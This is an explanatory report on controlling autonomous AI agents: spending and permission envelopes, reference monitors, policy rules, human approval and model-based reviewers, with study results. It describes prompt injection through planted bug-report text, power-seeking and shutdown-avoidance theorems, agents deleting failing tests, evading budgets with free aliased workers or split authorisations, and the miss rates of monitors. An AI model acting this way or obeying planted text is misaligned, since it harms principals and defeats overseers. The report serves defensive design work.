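# Limits on what autonomous AI agents may keep, acquire and do: technical and institutional controls

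## What an autonomous agent holds and where it can be limited

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as changing a file, sending an email or starting a server. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work, sometimes for hours without a person checking each step. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what an agent may hold, spend and do. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its envelope is the full set of limits for a task.

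Much of the theory behind such limits is half a century old. It dates from when many users shared one computer and engineers needed to stop one user's program from reading or damaging another's data. Agents fit that theory with one awkward difference, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out. In a conventional system, programmers fix the order of operations in code, whereas an agent works out its next step as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read.

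### The parts, and one tool call

A small company with an online shop might use an agent to maintain the shop's software. Each night the agent reads customers' bug reports, changes the code, rents a server for an hour to test the change, and leaves the result for an engineer to review. It has a monthly budget for servers and a file of notes from earlier nights.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) to probabilities for the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. An agent's ability to act and keep state comes from the parts around the model. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, assembling its input, passing on its tool calls and storing state. The tools are the operations the model can request, such as "edit file" or "create server". A memory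 store keeps notes and transcripts that the harness can load in a later session. Credentials are secrets or signed tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is acting or of what the holder may do. All this runs on a machine with a disk, a network connection and a user account, and by default the agent acts with that account's full rights.

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and needs a test server.

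1. The model produces structured text that names the tool "create server" and gives the size, the location and the duration.
2. The harness recognises a tool call, checks its form and compares it with any rules that the company has set. So far nothing has happened in the outside world.
3. The tool's code runs on the agent's machine, attaches a credential and sends a request to a cloud provider.
4. The provider checks the credential, the account's quota and the means of payment, then starts the server and the bill.
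5. The reply, with the server's address, goes back to the harness, which adds it to the model's text. The model produces its next output and the loop continues.

A limit can apply at several of these points. The harness can refuse the call, and the credential can work only for small servers. The machine's network settings can block all but a few addresses, and the provider can enforce a quota. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never rent large servers", comes before all of these and works only if the model complies. Once the provider has started the server, stopping the model doesn't stop the server, which keeps running and costing money until someone shuts it down.

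### Five properties that feed one another

| Property | What it covers | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Anything of the agent that outlasts its session: memory, jobs, accounts, keys, copies | A notes file and a nightly schedule |
| Credentials | Secrets and tokens that services accept | Access to the code repository and to the cloud provider |
| Money | Funds or credit the agent can commit | The server budget, and the bill for the model's own use |
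| Compute | Processors and storage on which it can run work | Its own machine and the rented servers |
| Permitted actions | Operations that the policy allows | Editing code and running tests, but not releasing the result to customers |

A separate rule for each row is not enough, because an agent can easily convert one kind of holding into another. With money, it can buy a server that stores a copy of a key and runs a scheduled job after the session in which the agent set it up has ended. So a company that forbids scheduled jobs on its own machine but gives the agent a budget and a general-purpose cloud credential has not ruled out persistence. Similarly, a credential for a cloud account with a payment card on file is in effect a source of money.

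Operating systems have long been able to cap the resources a program uses. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for counterparts in AI agents, searching documentation, source code and research literature. Their main cases were five widely used agent systems. Eleven mechanisms had carried over with essentially the same meaning. They found no counterpart for 65, including all six in the resource-accounting group. These counts deserve some caution because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. When they tested 25 mechanisms in experiments on three coding agents, 16 results matched the analysis, 7 made it more precise and 2 overturned it. The counts also cover only protections inside the agent. A company can still impose a cap from outside, at the cloud provider or the bank.

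### Capability, permission and authority

Suppose the shop's agent has permission to save drafts of help pages in a shared folder, but not to publish anything. At midnight, a separate program copies the folder's contents to the public website. The agent's permission covers only writing to the folder. Its authority is everything it can cause through the access it holds, and that includes publishing. Capability is the model's skill, which doesn't determine its authority. Access to the folder would give even a model too weak to write a coherent page the authority to publish, which a brilliant model without that access would lack.

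In the security literature, "capability" has another meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use some object. The same paper shows why a list of permissions is not enough to determine what a user can reach. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the file's access rules, whether he may change who may change them, and so on.

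Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, similarly object that the usual table of users and files records who has access at one moment but omits the rules for changing the entries. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, credit the distinction between permission and authority to Miller's thesis, and their formal definitions separate current from eventual bounds. Authority also depends on what the programs in between do, and Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, criticise analyses that consider only how access rights are arranged. If the midnight program held each new page until an engineer approved it, the agent would have the same permission as before but much less authority.

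The authorisation boundary separates the effects that a principal has allowed from all others. An agent with authority beyond that boundary might complete every task correctly and never use the excess. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluators should still count the unauthorised effects it could cause, as well as what it was seen to do. If the shop's agent has only written drafts for a year, that does not show that it is unable to publish.

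### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also shortens the list of programs to inspect when someone has misused an access right.

Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because it is hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and leave the question open for comment, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that can prepare a report by processing records locally or by sending them to a hosted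 service. Both methods produce the same report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another organisation. The minimum access therefore depends on the agent's plan, which it may choose only after it has started work. If the principal grants enough access for every conceivable plan, least privilege loses most of its benefit.

Least privilege says how much access to give. Something must then hold the agent to it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force about a user who has a legitimate account and writes programs to seize control of the machine. Locks and guards do not help against somebody already inside. The answer that his panel favoured was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

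- The monitor must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the program can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

He applied these to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was much too large to verify.

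Li and colleagues applied the same test to common defences for agents. Rules in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) met none of the three requirements, because the model may not follow them, other text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with them. Software that intercepts tool calls before they run met the first two requirements and partly met the third. A sandbox, which confines the whole agent from outside, met all three.

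Placing a control outside the model is not enough, though. In the experiments on deployed coding agents, some checks did not cover every route to the effect they were meant to prevent. Some products also use a second model as the monitor, and that model has to evaluate text the agent wrote.

### Why the limits matter without a hostile agent

The most common reasons for limits are ordinary mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent misreads a failed test as a server fault, rents another server, sees the same failure and rents a third. The agent's budget determines how much this mistake can cost. If the agent writes its wrong conclusion into the notes file, every later session starts from it. None of the five properties causes the error, but each affects how far it spreads.

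A badly specified task can do similar damage without any error in the ordinary sense. An agent told to "make all tests pass" can delete the failing test, and one told to keep the shop online at any cost can take that as permission to rent spare servers. Better wording only partly helps, because people often don't know exactly what they meant until they see what the agent has done.

Outsiders are another cause. Prompt injection is text written to change what a model does. In the direct form, the attacker addresses the model as a user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material the agent will read, such as a bug report sent to the shop's agent. Li and colleagues treat the indirect form as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that holds one party's authority and is induced by another to use it. The principal's instructions and a stranger's words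 reach the model in one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. Zhou and Zhang conclude that policy should let what an agent reads inform its decisions, but must not let it gain the power to approve anything merely by being read. A planted instruction can then do no more than the agent's own authority allows, which is a strong practical argument for keeping that authority small.

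A more theoretical argument is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire money and computing power and to keep operating, because these help it achieve that goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Omohundro (2008) and later books by Bostrom and Russell for this hypothesis, and proves a version of part of it.

Their setting is a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, actions that lead from state to state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function *R* that gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with a discount rate γ that makes later rewards count for less. Write *V\*(s)* for the total that such a policy expects from state *s*. The power of a state is then an average, *E*, over many possible reward functions:

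POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × *E*[*V\*(s)* − *R(s)*]

The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front keeps the sum finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

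The theorems compare two choices where the options behind one include a copy of the options behind the other. For any reward function, among the ways to shuffle which states carry which rewards, at least as many make the choice with more options optimal as make the other one optimal. In this model, shutdown is a state with no exit. By this count, a policy that maximises long-run average reward will avoid shutdown for most reward functions.

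The result assumes that policies are optimal, that the environment is finite and has the right symmetries, and that every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, although real designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and note that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Their claim about resource accumulation, which matters most for limits on money and compute, is only a conjecture. An action that leads to a more powerful state is also not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a state of power 3/4 and another to a state of power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

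A more basic objection is that training may not produce a policy that is close to optimal for the training reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself relies on the theorems, concedes that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question, and cites Turner's own argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. It also reports that Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. This extension loosens the assumption of optimality, but only tests on a particular trained model can show how that model behaves.

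A spending cap works the same way whichever of these causes is behind a request. The dispute matters for how strong the cap has to be, because an agent that has made a mistake hits the cap by accident, while one that pursued resources as a means to its goal would have a reason to look for a way around it.

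## Writing limits that software can check

People usually first write an agent's limits in ordinary language. The most general of these texts come from the companies that train the models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. A company that deploys an agent using one of these models builds on the developer's text, whether or not its staff have read it.

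### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model and the user to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and data access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. It must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not leave the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. If it passes work to other agents, it must make sure they keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

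OpenAI bars its models from pursuing computing power, data, credentials or their own survival as aims in themselves, and lets them consider these only as far as their instructions require. It also lists resource acquisition among high-risk activities, alongside hacking and creating sub-agents, and prohibits it unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. An agent may therefore rent a server if told to do so but, on a strict reading, not if told only to "keep the site fast".

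The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It still contains an example about booking a business trip to London with a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour deadline. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must never exceed these limits, even for the user's benefit. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the old and new texts by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has added a warning against getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

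Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved the duty to control side effects from the "root" level, which no user or developer can change, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. thezvi regrets the move but relays the view that it changes little, given what users could already do.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, and not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The words "would prohibit if asked" cover cases that nobody thought to list, but a program can't check whether an action meets that condition.

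### Why such text cannot refuse an action

A developer uses a text like the Model Spec to train the model, adjusting its internal numbers to make outputs in line with the text more likely. When the agent later requests a server, no component compares the request with the text. The document therefore cannot serve as a reference monitor, for much the same reason that a system prompt cannot.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that model behaviour alone could not mitigate every risk. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company says its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition either.

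The text is still worth having, because it can deal with situations that a fixed rule misses. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the new edition, that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Clubic describes a case in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop in a situation that depends on the supplier's bank details, although a $5,000 cap would let that payment through. In another case, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, which no limit on money or tools would have prevented.

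OpenAI also recommended recording each scope in a partly structured form, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit it. The suggested record has fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on particular tools, plus a free-text field for additional details. A program can compare a request with a list of tools, a time or a sum of money, but the free-text field still has to be interpreted, usually by the model.

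### An envelope for a website agent

Suppose the company with the online shop assigns its agent to maintain a small website for 30 days. The agent may spend up to $200. It may run one server and read one database, which contains customers' orders. It may not open new accounts, and nothing may remain active after day 30.

To check this, software needs a list, *G*, of everything the agent holds. Each item in *G* records a server, an account, a scheduled job, or the right to perform one operation on one object, and the day it ends. *G* also records every sum the agent has spent or promised. These spending records stay in *G* after the purchase expires, since otherwise the agent could spend $200, let the purchase lapse and have its spending counted from zero again.

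The envelope is then a predicate, *E(G)*, which is true if the holdings are within the limits and false otherwise. For the website agent, it has five clauses, and *E(G)* is true only when all five are true.

| Limit in words | Clause of *E(G)* | What the software must know |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to spend | cost(*G*) ≤ 200 | Every payment, and every running charge up to its end date |
| One server | servers(*G*) ≤ 1 | Servers at all providers, under any name |
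| Read access to one database *D* | data(*G*) ⊆ {read *D*} | Every data right that the agent's credentials carry |
| No new accounts | accounts(*G*) = 0 | Every registration, including free ones |
| No activity after day 30 | end(*x*) ≤ 30 for every *x* in *G* | When each item stops without further action |

Before the agent acquires an item *x*, the software checks the holdings that would result by evaluating *E(G ∪ {x})*. Say that at the end of day 10 the agent has spent $60, has no server and asks for one at $5 a day until day 30. The twenty days would cost $100 and bring the total to $160, so the check succeeds. A server at $8 a day would bring the total to $220, which is over the $200 limit, so the check fails even though the remaining $140 would pay for more than two weeks. A server with no end date fails the last clause at any price.

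Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, define an envelope this way but use a graph instead of a list, to also record which resources the agent used to obtain which others. They apply the predicate to what a provider has actually delivered, before the agent can use it.

### Downward closure

All five clauses have a property that Zhu and Wang require of every envelope, downward closure. Write *G* ≤ *H* if one can get from *H* to *G* by removing items or weakening them, for instance by allowing fewer operations, setting an earlier end date or taking away the right to delegate. The requirement is:

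if *E(H)* is true and *G* ≤ *H*, then *E(G)* is true.

They also require that *E* be true of an agent that holds nothing.

Under a downward-closed rule, taking access away can never push an agent outside its envelope. If an engineer suspects a problem on day 12, she can revoke the database credential at once without checking whether the change breaks another limit. An agent also cannot repair a breach by acquiring more, because adding to a set that breaks the rule always produces another set that breaks it. Two downward-closed rules applied together are also downward closed, so the company can add its cloud provider's limits to its own and keep the same guarantee.

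Some sensible requirements don't fit this form because an agent can violate them by removing something. For example, "The website must stay online" needs at least one server, so removing the only server violates it. Zhu and Wang put such requirements in a separate test of whether the task has succeeded. The separate test matters because a checker that refused every request would keep the agent inside its envelope even while the website went down.

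The rule "the agent may publish only while logging is on" is harder to classify. If logging is an item in *G*, removing it turns an allowed set into a forbidden one. Zhu and Wang's definitions make it possible to avoid this by attaching the logging duty to the right to publish. "Publish, with a log entry for each change" then counts as a weaker right than "publish", and dropping the duty counts as a gain in authority that needs a new check.

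### Limits on combinations

The database contains customers' names and addresses. An agent that can both read it and publish pages could put an address on the public website, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The company may let the agent do either job as long as it never has both rights at the same time.

Separate caps cannot express this. Let *r* be 1 if the agent can read private data and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be 1 if it can publish and 0 otherwise. The company wants to allow the (*r*, *p*) pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and to forbid (1,1). If it caps *r* at *a* and *p* at *b*, then *a* must be at least 1 to allow reading alone and *b* must be at least 1 to allow publishing alone, so (1,1) satisfies both caps. The company needs a clause that contains both variables, such as *r* + *p* ≤ 1. That clause is downward closed, since giving up either right can only lower the sum.

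Zhu and Wang point out that independent lists of allowed effects, data and users implicitly authorise every combination of their entries. A budget similarly fails to limit anything that is free. In one of their examples, the envelope allows a single active worker, but the agent enrols four free workers under four aliases, and its spending stays at zero. To catch this, the checker has to count workers and recognise that all four aliases have the same controller.

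Splitting the assignment can also defeat a limit. Suppose the company allows one worker in total but issues one authorisation for the website and another for its newsletter. A checker that counts workers separately under each authorisation would accept two. Zhu and Wang therefore pool all authorisations that have the same issuer, controlling party and policy version.

The clause *r* + *p* ≤ 1 still limits only the rights an agent holds at any one moment. On Monday the agent might read the orders and copy some of them into its notes file, then on Tuesday give up the right to read and receive the right to publish. It could then publish private data even though the sum never exceeded 1. One remedy is to treat the copy as a holding, so that *r* stays at 1 while the notes contain the data. Another is to check the history of actions as well as current holdings. Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou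 and Zhang's survey, keeps a session's history, scope and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on adequate restrictions and on the system deciding requests one at a time. If it decided two requests at once, it could approve each without taking the other into account.

Joint limits also block some useful work. If the agent has to publish stock levels that it reads from the database, *r* + *p* ≤ 1 prevents it from doing so. The company could give the agent a separate table of stock levels without personal data, which would need its own entry in the envelope. Setting this up takes an engineer some work, but it is safer than dropping the joint limit.

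### Where the policies come from

An engineer could write the five clauses for the website agent in an afternoon. A company with hundreds of agents and changing tasks would need many such policies, and researchers have tried several ways to produce them.

The most direct way to set limits that software can check is to write explicit rules. AgentSpec, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, lets people write rules triggered by particular events. Other systems automate part of the writing. GuardAgent generates checking code, and ShieldAgent extracts logical rules from policy documents. An engineer can read and test the result before the agent starts. But a checker can enforce only rules about information it receives. If it receives a tool's name and arguments but not the contents of a web page, it can't enforce a rule about personal data on that page.

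Deriving the policy from the task takes less labour. For "fix the broken contact form", a program might allow only edits to one directory and the sending of a test message. Conseca derives policies this way from context that somebody has designated as trusted. The context must be trusted because a policy derived from a customer's bug report would let the customer help to write it. MiniScope starts from the agent's proposed plan and selects permissions that cover it. DRIFT constrains the sequence of calls and their parameters, and can revise those constraints as the work proceeds. This makes the method practical for tasks that change, but its security then depends on who or what may approve the revisions.

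Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang caution that this tests relevance and does not grant authority. For instance, sending records to a hosted service can help with a task without being authorised.

A third approach uses the person's earlier choices to predict what they would allow. If the shop's engineer has approved the same kind of test server twenty times, the system might approve the next one without asking. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call those rules do not approve to an assistant, which can consult the user. OpenAI points out in the Model Spec that too many requests for confirmation teach people to approve everything automatically, and prediction helps with this problem. But automatic approval also makes the record of earlier choices less reliable, because twenty approvals may show that the engineer had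 stopped reading the requests. Earlier choices are also a poor guide to an action that the agent has never requested.

The company could reasonably write the website agent's five outer limits by hand, since they change rarely and a mistake in them would be serious, and let software derive narrower permissions for each night's work. Downward closure makes this safe as long as the derived policy only removes rights, because a badly derived policy can stop the agent from finishing a task but can't let it exceed the outer limits.

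### One rule, and what the translation loses

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules that Amazon developed. A first attempt at the website agent's right to rent a server might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"website-agent",
  action == Action::"createServer",
  resource == Project::"website"
) when {
  context.day <= 30 &&
  context.runningServers == 0 &&
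  context.spentCents + context.priceCents <= 20000
};
```

The first part names the agent, the operation and the project. The conditions after "when" require that the day is no later than 30, no server is running, and past spending plus the price is at most $200, counted in cents. Cedar refuses any request that no "permit" rule matches. It does not keep a running total, so the company's own software has to supply the values under "context" with each request.

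The rule omits parts of the instructions. The company wanted no activity after day 30, but the rule checks only the day of the request, so the agent can rent a server on day 29 that runs until someone shuts it down. The rule also doesn't specify which price to check. If the software supplies the price for the first day, the rule will approve a server whose total cost is far above $200. Finally, the company allowed only one server, but the rule counts only running servers, and one that the agent has switched off may still have a copy of the orders on its disk.

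The engineer can fix most of this by adding the condition `context.serverEndDay <= 30`, defining the price as the full cost up to that end date, and counting every server that exists, whether or not it is running. The provider still has to shut the server down on the agreed day, and no wording in the rule can guarantee that.

None of these faults would cause an error message. The first version is valid Cedar, and it gives the right answer for an ordinary request on day 3. Zhou and Zhang note that the correctness of such systems depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction. This is true whether an engineer or a language model does the translating. As a precaution, the engineer can test the finished rule against situations that the original sentence should forbid, such as a server rented on day 29 with no end date. The person who set the limit should list these situations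 before anyone writes code, because the rule's author is likely to repeat any misreading in the tests.

### What no checker can decide in general

Even a perfect translation does not settle the question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara, whether a user could ever obtain a particular right through some chain of permitted steps. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. A right "leaks" if some command can put it in a cell that did not already contain it.

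They proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system and starting table, whether a given right can leak. In the proof, they built a table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cells represent the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and commands represent its steps. They arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine halts. Since no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts, none can decide for every system and table whether a right leaks.

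The problem is decidable in some restricted cases described in the same paper. One is when each command performs only one elementary change. Another is when commands cannot create new users, programs or objects, because the table then has finitely many possible states and a program can search them, though the search may take far too long on a large system. The take-grant model, from the same period, instead fixes a simple set of rules for passing rights on, and its test takes time proportional to the size of the system.

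The second case doesn't cover an agent that can create servers, accounts and other agents. Someone can still prove that one particular system is safe, however, and an envelope makes prediction less important. Suppose *E(G)* is true at the start, and the software permits a change only if *E* is true of the result. Then *E* stays true after every change, however many new things the agent creates. The software only has to evaluate the next change, without working out where a chain of changes might lead.

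Zhu and Wang use this approach only for kinds of acquisition registered in advance, and do not claim to solve the general problem. They require every check to terminate. Their proofs also assume that every acquisition and every protected use passes through the checker, and that the checker can determine, or at least safely overestimate, what each new resource allows the agent to do. If any of this information is missing, the checker must refuse, so an agent may lose access to a harmless resource whose provider describes it badly.

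The envelope also does not account for programs that the company adds later. If an engineer adds a program like the midnight one that publishes the drafts folder, *E(G)* remains true unless someone updates that folder's entry.

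## Checking actions before they take effect

An envelope limits what an agent may hold, but an agent can also do harm with access it already has. Suppose the company lets its website agent send email so that it can test the site's contact form. The agent can also read customers' orders, and emailing them out would be a serious leak even though the agent had acquired nothing new. A person or a program therefore has to check each message before it is sent.

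### One email, from request to record

On day 12, a customer reports that the contact form is broken. The agent repairs it and asks to send a test message to the shop's engineer.

1. The harness intercepts the call and holds it.
2. The checking software reads the tool's name and its arguments, here the recipient, the text and any attachment. It also looks up anything indirect. If the recipient is a mailing list, it finds out who is on the list.
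3. It evaluates the policy using these values and the current state, such as the date and the number of messages already sent.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
5. It records the request, the decision and the version of the policy. Once the tool has run, it adds the result.

The check is useful only if the action that runs is the one the software examined. If somebody adds an outsider to the mailing list after step 3, the message reaches a person the check did not cover. ZTAC, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang review, identifies the actual target before the decision and confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches it.

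Suppose the bug report also contains a planted instruction to email the month's orders to an outside address, and the agent requests a tool call to send that email too. Developers have four main ways to decide whether to allow such a call.

| Method | What it examines | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The tool's name and arguments | The same call under the same policy always gets the same answer |
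| Human approval | Whatever the prompt displays | No action that needs approval runs until someone says yes |
| A second model | The proposed action and part of the conversation | Nothing certain, only a measured error rate |
| Data tracking | The origin of each value in the call | Untrusted text cannot change the plan, and data goes only where the policy permits |

### Fixed rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. The software applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the contact form, one rule might allow "send email" only when the recipient is the engineer. The planted request then fails because it has a different recipient, however persuasive the bug report was. By default,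 the agent receives an error message with the reason and can carry on with its task.

A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since it may have read planted text by then, Shi and colleagues compare the old and new policies without using a language model. Write *A(P)* for the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

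*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

To test this, the system uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that *P′* would allow and *P* would not. If no such call exists, the system adopts *P′* automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, whatever the model has read.

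AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests attacks on agents by planting instructions in emails, bank records and similar material. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a simulated user who approved every expansion, so the proof about shrinking permissions did not contribute to the results. The results show how well a language model drafted the rules, and its first draft alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewers had few decisions to make.

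Stricter rules can make agents less useful. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in usefulness on AgentDojo, even with simulated human approval for some of the refused calls.

Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules on tool calls also cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs, such as text that leads a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text could lead the update step to relax the policy. The solver would flag the change as an expansion, but someone would still have to refuse it.

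Some restrictions don't fit into rules of this kind. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels supported a figure well below that. For example, the product's permission patterns can't express "Never commit secrets", because they match only commands, paths and domains, not the content of a file.

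### Human approval

A person can judge content and context if the approval prompt shows them and the person reads it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, it counts 105 in which user review played a part. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so a few reports had both problems.

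*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

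Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a readable proposal than to another command.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic published the result to support its own product. Even so, the fall is what one would expect from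 approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after many similar requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Either choice reduces interruptions but widens the agent's access for every later session.

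A better approach is for agents to ask for approval less often and about actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing in which agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit any job to the computing system and to write anywhere else in the home directory, since such a write could change their own permissions. A similar rule would let the website agent edit pages freely but require it to ask before sending anything to a new recipient.

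### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's version, auto mode, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Read-only operations and edits inside the project folder run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and text planted in a bug report doesn't reach it directly. A quick yes-or-no pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower pass then reconsiders the flagged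 actions with written reasoning.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, and auto-review examines only its requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The outputs let the reviewer check where a value came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do, but they also expose the reviewer to any hostile text they contain.

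*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer approach, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
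|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | Missed 9.7% |
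| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

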